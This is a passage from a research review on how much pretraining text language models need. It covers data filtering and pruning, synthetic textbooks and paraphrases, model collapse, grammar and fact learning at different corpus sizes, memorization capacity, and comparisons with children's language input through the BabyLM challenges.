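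Cleaning changed all the constants in the formula, often improving one while worsening another. In one set of fits, the text term was about 1,537/D^0.23 for a lightly filtered corpus and about 157/D^0.16 after further filtering and the removal of exact duplicates. The cleaner corpus gives a much smaller text term at ordinary scales, but the term then shrinks more slowly as text is added, so the ranking of two corpora in small experiments may reverse in large ones.

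The fits are also evidence against the simplest theories based on rare words. Across 12 versions of the corpus, the Zipf exponent had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the scaling exponent for text.

Their boldest estimates depend on extrapolation. At the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, they calculate that removing exact duplicates, which shrinks the corpus by only 17 percent, makes training 100 times as efficient, and that the best number of tokens per parameter varies up to 182-fold between versions. But the standard fit put the irreducible loss close to zero for 59 percent of the pairs of training and test text, so the data did not determine the constants well. A more stable fit preserved the general trends, which are more credible than the factors of 100 and 182. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the ratio of tokens to parameters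 is similar across different methods of selecting text.

### Keeping only the most informative examples

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that careful selection of training examples could reduce error faster than a power law. They analysed a perceptron, a simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With randomly chosen examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples. Most new examples lie far from the boundary, and the network already classifies them correctly, so each one adds less information than the last.

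Examples close to the decision boundary between classes are harder and more informative. If a developer keeps only the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller share as the original collection grows, the error can fall exponentially as the number of kept examples increases. If the share stays fixed, the error eventually goes back to following the ordinary power law.

This result has two conditions:

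- The original collection must be large. With few examples, it is better to keep the easy ones, because the network has not yet learned the basics.
- The ranking by difficulty must be accurate. If it comes from a network whose boundary is tilted 20 degrees from the true one, then for large collections, keeping less than 46 percent of the examples brings no further benefit.

Sorscher and colleagues also found error falling faster than a power law in image classifiers. On ImageNet, however, their best methods could discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples individually generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, where the largest gains should appear. Even perfect pruning would reduce only the data used in training, because someone would still have to collect the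 large set to choose from.

### When a filter removes too much

With enough compute, training on unfiltered text can work better than training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, adjusting the weight decay and the number of passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached their lowest loss when trained on the unfiltered text. The test text came from three cleaner collections, so the raw sample had no advantage from resembling it.

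The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the experiment compares a small amount of good text, repeated many times, with a large amount of mixed text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) separates the effects of quality and repetition in models with 100 million parameters. Better text gave a lower loss when the amount of repetition was equal, but when the best slice held only 26 million tokens, loosening the filter worked better than repeating that slice.

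Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire pool of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on the text kept by one common filter once compute reaches about 10^30 operations. That is more than 25,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so by their estimate filtering remains worthwhile at that model's scale. But their results also show that text that looks worthless can contain information, and that larger models are better at using it.

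### Small models trained on simple stories

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) made a corpus easier to learn by narrowing its subject matter. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a child of three or four would know. To keep the stories varied, they asked for each one to include a random noun, verb and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, along with features such as a plot twist or a bad ending.

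"TinyStories" trained small models on simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to grade their completions of about 50 story openings. A model with under 10 million parameters scored 7.7 out of 10 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency with the opening. GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on web text, scored 6.4 and 6.0. The test favored the smaller model because it matched that model's training text, which the grader had helped to write. Still, the result shows that a network does not need hundreds of millions of parameters to write coherent English.

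Restricting the vocabulary removes most of the rare words and facts that make ordinary text hard to learn. TinyStories therefore weakens the 2016 claim for grammar and simple coherence, but not for predicting all kinds of text.

### Textbooks for programming

Microsoft's phi models applied a similar idea to more practical tasks. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model, on 6 billion tokens of filtered code and related text and under 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5. They made about eight passes over this corpus and then fine-tuned the model on exercises that GPT-3.5 also wrote. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short Python functions, phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6 percent.

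Much of that lead came from fine-tuning on exercises that resembled the test, which raised phi-1's score from 29 percent. A comparison between models with 350 million parameters better isolates the effect of the pretraining text. With unfiltered code, the score levelled off at 12.2 percent after about 200 billion training tokens. Filtered code gave 17.7 percent with fewer than half as many training steps, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised this to 20.1 percent.

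The next model, phi-1.5, extended the approach to general reasoning. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that a version trained only on filtered web text beat existing models of similar size. One of those models was trained on a full web dataset, of which phi-1.5's developers had used 15 percent. Adding synthetic text improved phi-1.5's results further. The later phi-3 models also combined heavily filtered web pages with synthetic text, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

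These models do not clearly show that a small corpus is enough. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned from very large corpora, and the stories and textbooks they wrote contained some of that knowledge in a shorter and clearer form. The large corpora were therefore still necessary, but at an earlier stage. Even phi-1's filter depended on GPT-4, which rated about 100,000 samples so that a simpler program could learn to rate the rest.

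The savings are real despite this objection, because once a large model has written a good corpus, many developers can train small models on it. A small model can also outperform the larger one, as phi-1 did when it slightly outscored GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, at 50.6 percent against 47. But to show that model-written text reduces the total need for human text, an experiment has to train the model that writes the text on the same small corpus. Kim and colleagues did this when they distilled an ensemble trained on 200 million tokens. Their method lowered the loss considerably, but the loss remained far above what more human text could achieve.

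### What a paraphrase is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much paraphrased text is worth compared with new text. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, in styles such as a table or a list of questions and answers. They then trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on the originals and the paraphrases, or on repeated passes over the originals, and fitted this formula:

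L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηX)^β

U is the number of original tokens, and X is the number of extra tokens produced by paraphrasing or repetition. The effectiveness η is the value of an extra token relative to a new one, from 0 (useless) to 1 (equally useful). As X grows, η falls along the same curve as in the 2023 formula for repetition, so the extra tokens together are never worth more than r times the original corpus. The 2023 formula fixed r at about 15, but Qin and colleagues found that r falls as models grow and as the amount of original text per parameter rises. The table gives r at 20 original tokens per parameter, calculated from their fitted constants.

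| Model size | r for repetition | r for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion original tokens, paraphrases are worth at most about 8 or 9 billion new tokens, and repetition about 48 billion. Paraphrases help very small models more than repetition does, but according to this fit they are almost useless at 7 billion parameters.

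That last estimate is uncertain because it concerns a model more than ten times the size of any they trained, and because a better writer might produce more useful paraphrases. The test text came from the original corpus, which could also have favoured repetition. However, scores on other benchmarks followed the loss in the same way for both methods, so a large bias is less likely.

Other studies are more favourable to rewriting. Qin and colleagues cite work in which rephrased web pages made training about three times as fast, and other work in which mixtures with about 30 percent rephrased text made it five to ten times as fast. Faster training does not show how much rewriting can extend a corpus once new text has run out, so these results don't directly contradict the ceiling. Ardalani and colleagues also found that mixing rewritten and natural text worked better than using either alone.

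### Training repeatedly on model output

If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, quality can decline with each generation, an effect researchers call model collapse. Rare words and facts are the most vulnerable. A fact that occurs once in a billion words will often be missing from a sample of a few hundred million, and a model trained on that sample cannot recover it. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which the rare parts of the original distribution disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit and its spread shrinks to zero.

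Human text can slow or prevent the decline. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each one includes too little fresh real data, and that keeping the real data from earlier generations reduces collapse. Researchers disagree about whether this is a complete solution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse does not occur if synthetic text is added to the real text instead of replacing it, while *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites other work arguing that this only delays collapse. The successes with textbooks and paraphrases don't settle the dispute, because they involved only one round of generation by models that had learned from human text.

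## What models learn from corpora of different sizes

Loss combines everything a model has learned into one number, so a falling loss doesn't reveal what the extra text taught. To find out, researchers train models on corpora of different sizes and test their abilities separately. These abilities fall roughly into four kinds:

- Grammar is knowing which sentences are acceptable. Researchers test it with pairs of sentences.
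- Meaning includes working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Researchers usually look for it in the network's internal numbers.
- World knowledge covers facts, such as where Dante was born, and common sense. Tests ask questions or leave a blank to fill in.
- Task skill is using all of this to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers fine-tune the model on labelled examples of a task and score it on new ones.

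Models learn most grammar from 10 to 100 million words, while their world knowledge and task skill keep improving with billions.

### Pairs of sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a language model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The 67,000 pairs were generated from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 words, and cover 12 grammatical phenomena. Guessing would score 50 percent. A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens scored only 61 percent, so counts of short word sequences are not enough to do well.

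Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6 percent of the time, and the majority vote of 20 people matched it 96.4 percent of the time. Comparisons with people generally use the lower figure, which makes models look closer to human level.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates because the sentences they produce are often implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had argued that implausible meanings do little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd and differ only in grammar. That argument doesn't address the lack of variety, so a high BLiMP score is weaker evidence of how well a model handles the more complicated sentences in real text.

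### Probing classifiers

A network represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. To test whether these numbers contain grammatical information, researchers freeze the network and train a small second program, called a probing classifier, to predict a property such as the word's part of speech from the numbers alone.

A classifier may learn the task with little help from the network, so Zhang and colleagues also probed networks with random parameters and counted only the improvement over them. They used a second kind of probing, which measures how many bits are needed to describe the correct labels to someone who already has the network's representations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the classifier, so information that is hard to extract takes more bits.

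Neither method can show that the network uses the information when it predicts words.

### RoBERTa on 1 million to 30 billion words

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve RoBERTa models, three trained at each of four corpus sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words). The text was three parts Wikipedia to one part self-published books. For each size, the models' developers had tried 10 to 25 combinations of settings, stopped each run when perplexity on held-out text stopped improving, and kept the three best models. Zhang and colleagues also tested the public RoBERTa model, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

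On the probing tasks, about 10 million words were enough for 90 percent of the attainable improvement in syntax, which here means parts of speech and the grammatical links between words. Scores for meaning rose slightly later and were still rising slowly after 100 million words. The exception was a task that requires common sense to decide what a pronoun refers to, as in "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too small". Its scores rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, though they were less reliable than the others. Counting bits gave similar results for most tasks.

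BLiMP scores rose more slowly. The table gives percentages overall and for five of the phenomena, each with an unacceptable example sentence. Scores for the four smaller corpora are averages over three models.

| Phenomenon | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Noun agreement ("that chairs") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
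| Verb agreement ("These casseroles disgusts Kayla") | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Missing objects ("Brett knew that many waiters find") | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Limits on questions ("Which is John fixing bikes?") | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers ("No boy knew at most six guys") | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

The best model trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people overall, but results varied widely between grammatical patterns. Models had learned noun agreement almost completely at 10 million words, while scores for limits on questions rose by 13 points between 1 million and 100 million words and by another 19 points with the largest corpus. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to learn because it is very common and usually involves words that are close together, while the question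 patterns are rarer and span longer distances. So 100 million words seem to be enough for common grammar, but rare constructions need far more text. The scores in the last column also reflect the type of text, since only the largest corpus contained news and web pages.

With 10 million words, the models had made only 62 percent of their eventual improvement over chance on BLiMP, compared with about 90 percent on the syntax probes. Models apparently need less text to encode a grammatical feature than to use it reliably. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, RoBERTa could likewise extract many grammatical features after little pretraining, but needed billions of words before it relied on them more than on superficial clues when generalizing.

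The published version of Zhang and colleagues' work added a test of factual knowledge called LAMA, in which the model fills in a missing word in each of over 50,000 statements. They found that most scores on it rose fastest after 100 million words, and many showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion. They expected scores on the SuperGLUE tasks to keep improving with 10 to 100 times more text than that.

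"When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?" does not fully explain what drives the gains on SuperGLUE. Knowledge of facts is the obvious candidate, but overall improvement on facts began to slow between 1 billion and 30 billion words, while improvement on SuperGLUE did not. Raffel and colleagues reported a conflicting result. They trained models for 34 billion tokens each and found that about 500 million unique tokens, repeated 64 times, gave similar results on such tasks to 34 billion unique ones. Their models were larger and had a different design, but some of the apparent need for more text may still be a need for longer training, since the RoBERTa developers stopped each run early.

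### Other tests of grammar

van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, tested verb agreement in 125 LSTMs of five sizes, trained on 2 to 80 million words of Wikipedia. When the verb came straight after its subject, accuracy was already 95.6 percent with 2 million words and over 99 percent with 10 million. It levelled off at around 70 percent in sentences like "The movies the security guard has are good", where the verb "has" belongs with "guard" and not with "movies". Networks with more than 400 units per layer did no better overall, and doubling the corpus helped only some of the time.

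Van Schijndel and colleagues estimated that LSTMs would need over 10 billion words to match people on the harder constructions, assuming each doubling of the corpus helped as much as the best one they saw. Warstadt and colleagues forecast that LSTMs and an early transformer would need well over 10^20 tokens to reach human level on the two hardest phenomena in BLiMP, because they improved so slowly on them. These phenomena are the limits on how questions can be formed and on where words like "ever", which need a negative context, can appear.

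When trained on 30 billion words, RoBERTa scored within 4 to 7 points of people on both phenomena. Even with 100 million words, it averaged 78 percent on words like "ever", while an LSTM trained on 83 million scored 52 percent. The comparison is not exact, because RoBERTa uses the text on both sides of a word and needs a different scoring method. But the forecasts evidently applied to particular networks, not to the amount of text needed to learn grammar in general.

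A newer learning curve shows that scores also depend heavily on the model. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored 74.4 percent on BLiMP after training on about 300 billion tokens, and one with 410 million scored 80.5 percent. The smaller model did worse than RoBERTa models of similar size trained on only 100 million words. Pythia predicts each token only from the tokens before it, and its corpus includes much material unlike the simple sentences in BLiMP.

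In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) retested the twelve smaller-corpus RoBERTa models. They first used a probe that reconstructs the tree of grammatical links in a sentence. For models trained on 1 million words, it recovered 56 percent of the links on average, rising to 61 percent with 10 million words, 69 percent with 100 million and 74 percent with 1 billion. These gains came at larger corpus sizes than the simpler probes would suggest.

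In tests on six groups of grammatical constructions, the models trained on 1 billion words did best in only three. Two models trained on the same 100 million words differed by 15 points, and the better one beat all the models trained on ten times as much text. At this scale, chance and training settings can therefore matter as much as a tenfold difference in text, so small differences between grammar scores mean little.

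### Rare facts

Learning facts depends more directly on the amount of text, because a model can't deduce where Dante was born from sentences about other things. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in several training corpora that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were 10,000.

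The count is rough because, in a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some of it. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether matching documents cause the higher accuracy. They chose trivia questions with different numbers of matching documents in a web corpus, deleted all of those documents, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents. A model trained on the full corpus had already done poorly on questions with few, so accuracy on those had little room to fall. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion,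 which may explain a little of the drop.

They argue that collecting several times more text of the same kind would help only slightly. Different corpora also tend to be similar in which facts they cover well. The number of matching documents per question had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.97 between any two of the five corpora they compared.

Larger models learn more rare facts from the same corpus, but the improvement with size is slow. Each time BLOOM's size was multiplied by a fixed factor, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents rose by about the same amount. If this trend held, matching human accuracy would take a model with over 10^18 parameters, millions of times larger than BLOOM. This figure is very rough, since Kandpal and colleagues elsewhere give 10^15 as an example.

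Retrieval is a remedy that requires far fewer resources. A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. When given three paragraphs from a simple keyword search of Wikipedia, models answered more questions correctly at every level of rarity, and the gain was largest for rare facts. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on retrieval, notes that models relying on memory also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

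Among newer models, larger ones still recall more facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Given a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even the largest model could not reliably identify the person's field and one piece of their work.

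At a given size, newer models were hardly more accurate on these facts than older ones. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for reasoning and other skills, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Li concludes that better methods can fit more skill into a small model, but not many more facts.

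The relationship with size comes partly from how Li selected the questions, dropping those that a more capable reference model missed and a less capable one got right. Larger models also usually train on more text, so the result can't separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size. The lack of improvement over time is more informative, since methods and corpora both changed a great deal.

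### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on short biographies of invented people. A program wrote each biography from a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because these details were random, a model could reproduce them reliably only by storing them, so its accuracy gave a lower limit on the number of bits it had stored.

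Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in different wordings during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Each biography states about 50 bits of information in about 50 words, so filling that store to 1 bit per parameter takes roughly 100 words of training text per parameter, and filling it to 2 bits takes roughly 2,000. Either way, the total grows in proportion to the model's size. This is a separate reason for the 2016 claim that large models need a lot of text, because much of their storage would otherwise stay empty.

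Real corpora are much less efficient than these biographies. They repeat common facts far more often than necessary, mention most facts only a few times, and contain a lot of text that states no useful facts. When each useful fact was presented 100 times but seven eighths of the training tokens were random biographies that recurred too rarely to learn, the models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to about half, which suggests that a model can learn which sources are worth remembering.

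In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured raw memorization by training small transformers on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. They calculated how many bits each model saved in encoding its training data. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the bits used to represent each parameter raised this capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83.

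The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the experiment. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Across studies, the estimates have the same order of magnitude, and storage grows roughly in proportion to model size.

Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on real text memorizes its training examples until its capacity is full. With more text, it memorizes less of each example and relies more on general patterns. This somewhat supports the idea that large networks need large corpora to keep them from memorizing, but the amount required is modest. If text carries about 3.6 bits per token that even a good model can't predict, a corpus exceeds the model's capacity at roughly one token per parameter, a twentieth of the ratio used for Chinchilla.

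### Knowledge of a language and knowledge of the world

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language. For each part of the language, they calculated the number of bits needed to single out what the speaker knows from everything a learner might have considered possible.

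| Part of the language | Best estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 550,000 to 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it would fit in a model with about 6 million parameters. Eldan and Li's models wrote stories with under 10 million parameters, which makes such a small size less implausible, though those models used a very small vocabulary.

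The sum is only suggestive. Almost all of it comes from word meanings, and that part is based on 40,000 words, each represented in 300 dimensions with 1 bit per dimension. Other reasonable assumptions give anywhere from 0.4 million to 20 million parameters. The figure of 2 bits per parameter also comes from models that recalled random facts after 1,000 exposures to each, while a speaker has to apply grammar and word meanings to new sentences. The same arithmetic gives about 350 parameters for English syntax, and a network that small almost certainly couldn't process English sentences. The number of bits a learner stores also doesn't determine how much text it takes to learn them.

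Even so, these uncertainties are too small to close the gap between language and world knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's upper limit of 14 billion bits for Wikipedia and textbooks is over 1,000 times the estimate for a language, and over 300 times the upper limit for a language. The true content may be well below 14 billion bits, but the training experiments also suggest a large gap, since common grammar needs tens of millions of words and facts still improve with tens of billions. World knowledge therefore drives the demand for large models and large corpora much more than grammar does. Letting a model look facts up could reduce that demand, but it is less clear how much text the model would still need for common sense and the skills that SuperGLUE measures.

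## Children and models trained on child-sized corpora

Children are the strongest counterexample to the claim that a good model of language needs a very large corpus. A child becomes a fluent speaker after hearing roughly 10 to 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. But children differ from models in many ways besides how much language they receive. Researchers have therefore trained models on child-sized corpora to see how much of the gap in data improved methods can close.

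### How many words children hear

The usual figure of 100 million words is an upper estimate of how many words a child hears in 12 years. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over 12 years this comes to 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up to 100 million. A child reaches 10 million words between the ages of two and five.

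These counts are rough. They cover all speech around a child, including conversations between other people, and researchers disagree about how much children learn from those. The amount of speech addressed to the child can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. The counts also leave out reading, which matters more as children grow older. Other estimates are higher. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite research suggesting that children process grammar like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At 2 to 7 million words a year, they would have heard only 10 to 35 million by that age.

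Errors of this size hardly affect the comparison with large models. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts children's early input at 10^7 to 10^8 words and large models' corpora at 10^12 to 10^13, so the models get between ten thousand and a million times as much. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B are about 11 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times the upper estimate for a twelve-year-old.

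### The poverty of the stimulus

Long before large language models existed, linguists argued about how children learn language from so little input. In 1965 Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints, known as Universal Grammar, on which grammars they consider. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

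Questions are the standard example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", a child could move either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children learn the correct rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the other one.

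Supporters of statistical learning reply that a learner with no built-in grammar could find the right rule from indirect evidence spread over many other sentences. Piantadosi applied this reply in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) to language models, which learn syntax well without built-in grammatical rules. Kodner, Payne and Heinz answered the same year that the models left Chomsky's puzzle unsolved because they had needed several orders of magnitude more text than a child receives. They added that language models are about as informative about children as aeroplanes are about how birds fly.

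Much of this dispute depends on the amount of training text. Yedetore and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on a child-sized corpus of 9.6 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. They then trained the networks to form questions, using only examples for which both rules give the same question. On sentences where the rules give different questions, the transformer followed the correct rule 26 percent of the time and the LSTM 15 percent, according to Bazin and colleagues.

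Other constructions from this debate were also difficult. Yang and colleagues wrote 4,500 sentence pairs to test them. A version of GPT-2 chose the acceptable sentence in 65 percent of the pairs after training on 10 million words of mostly child-oriented text, and in 69 percent after 50 million. It did hardly better than chance on pairs of questions with either amount.

These results count against Piantadosi's conclusion, but they don't show that children need an inborn grammar. The results cover only a few ordinary network designs, and another general-purpose learner might succeed on the same text. Bazin and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion.

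### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers try to get the best results they can from a small corpus. The main tracks limit the corpus to 100 million or 10 million words. About 56 percent of the first official corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles, and about 40 percent was intended or suitable for children. Only about 4 million words came from recorded conversations with children, because fewer than 10 million words of transcribed child-directed speech were available.

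The winning systems mostly changed the network or the training task. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, predicts hidden words, and each of its layers receives a weighted combination of the outputs of all earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns to predict both the next word and hidden words. The table shows the accuracy Bazin and colleagues report on BLiMP, the set of grammar pairs on which individual people score 88.6 percent.

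| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in the standard way | 66% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| Hidden-word model that practises harder words more (2025) | 71% | not reported |
| Masked diffusion model (2025) | not reported | 77% |

(For GPT-BERT with 10 million words, they give one figure in their text and another in a table.)

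GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, did about as well as RoBERTa had with 30 billion (85 percent). On this test, better methods made up for a roughly 300-fold difference in training text. The scores come from different evaluation programs, so a gap of one or two points means little.

A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a language model that had learned from a much larger corpus. This indirect access to more data probably explains little of GPT-BERT's result for grammar, because ELC-BERT scored almost as well using only the official 2023 corpus.

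The 2023 winners also beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, in the competition's overall evaluation. That evaluation covered grammar and language tasks for which the models received further training, so it doesn't show that the winners were better in general.

In 2025 the BabyLM organizers limited the number of words a model could see during training, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that more passes over the data had improved scores the year before, but that a child is unlikely to hear the same text dozens or hundreds of times. The limit probably accounts for some of the lower scores in the last two rows of the table.

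Charpentier and colleagues also tried to replace fine-tuning with instructions and examples in the model's input, but models of this size couldn't learn tasks that way. They cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is more than the new limit allows. The obstacle could therefore be the length of training as well as the size of the corpus.

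### Chinese and other languages

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition, entered by eighteen teams, with 102 million words of Chinese and no limit on the number of passes through the text. A model with 14 million parameters averaged 61.0 on eight tests of language understanding, compared with 57.8 for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 40 times as many parameters and was trained on a far larger corpus. A Chinese version of BERT, also trained on much more text, scored 66.0. Six of the eight tests involved fine-tuning, which may reduce the advantage of a larger corpus, and on one of these all the entries scored within 2.3 points of each other.

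The widest gap was on knowledge of Chinese characters, where the best entry scored 91.6 and Qwen3-0.6B scored 61.2. The winning team had added 6.8 million words of facts to its training text, including statements about how characters sound and which parts they contain. Well-chosen text substituted for a large amount of ordinary text here, but only on a narrow subject that the team knew the test would cover.

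For *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) assembled child-oriented corpora in 45 languages and trained a model with 17 million parameters on each. Nine of the corpora match the content of about 100 million English words, and the others are smaller. The models trained on the larger corpora usually chose the right form in over 80 percent of agreement tests (94 percent for French and 82 percent for English). They stayed close to chance in reading comprehension and most tests of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen3-0.6B did much better on most of these.

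The split between grammar and knowledge therefore isn't unique to English. But the models were very small, and Gülbahar and colleagues found that knowledge of the properties of things keeps improving with model size even on a child-sized corpus, so some of the failures may be due to the models' small size.

The 2026 BabyLM Challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. Outside that track, work continues on other languages, including French. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model trained under the 100-million-word limit that scored 86.0 percent on grammar pairs in Quebec French. The best English score in the multilingual track was 80.8 percent in early May 2026, but the French and English tests contain different constructions.

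### Transcripts from twenty families

Most BabyLM text is only loosely similar to what a child hears. Feng and colleagues used a closer match, BabyView, a collection of videos recorded at home from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, first on each family's separately and then on all of them combined. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, and the total was 2.8 million.

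They used a set of grammar pairs with simple vocabulary and removed any test item containing a token that never appeared in the transcripts. The table gives the scores of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would score 50 percent on every test.

| Training text | Grammar | Properties of things | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
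| Largest single family | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

More transcripts clearly helped with grammar, but the other two tests detected practically no learning. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home may contain too little information about the wider world. That may be true, but 2.8 million tokens is also very little text, about what one child hears in three months to a year.

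They also trained models on 10 to 200 million words of GPT-4-written dialogue between children and adults. Scores on all the tests rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, and the gains on meaning and world knowledge were larger than with the real transcripts. GPT-4's dialogues probably state more facts than family conversations. But the smallest of these corpora was several times larger than all the BabyView transcripts combined, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

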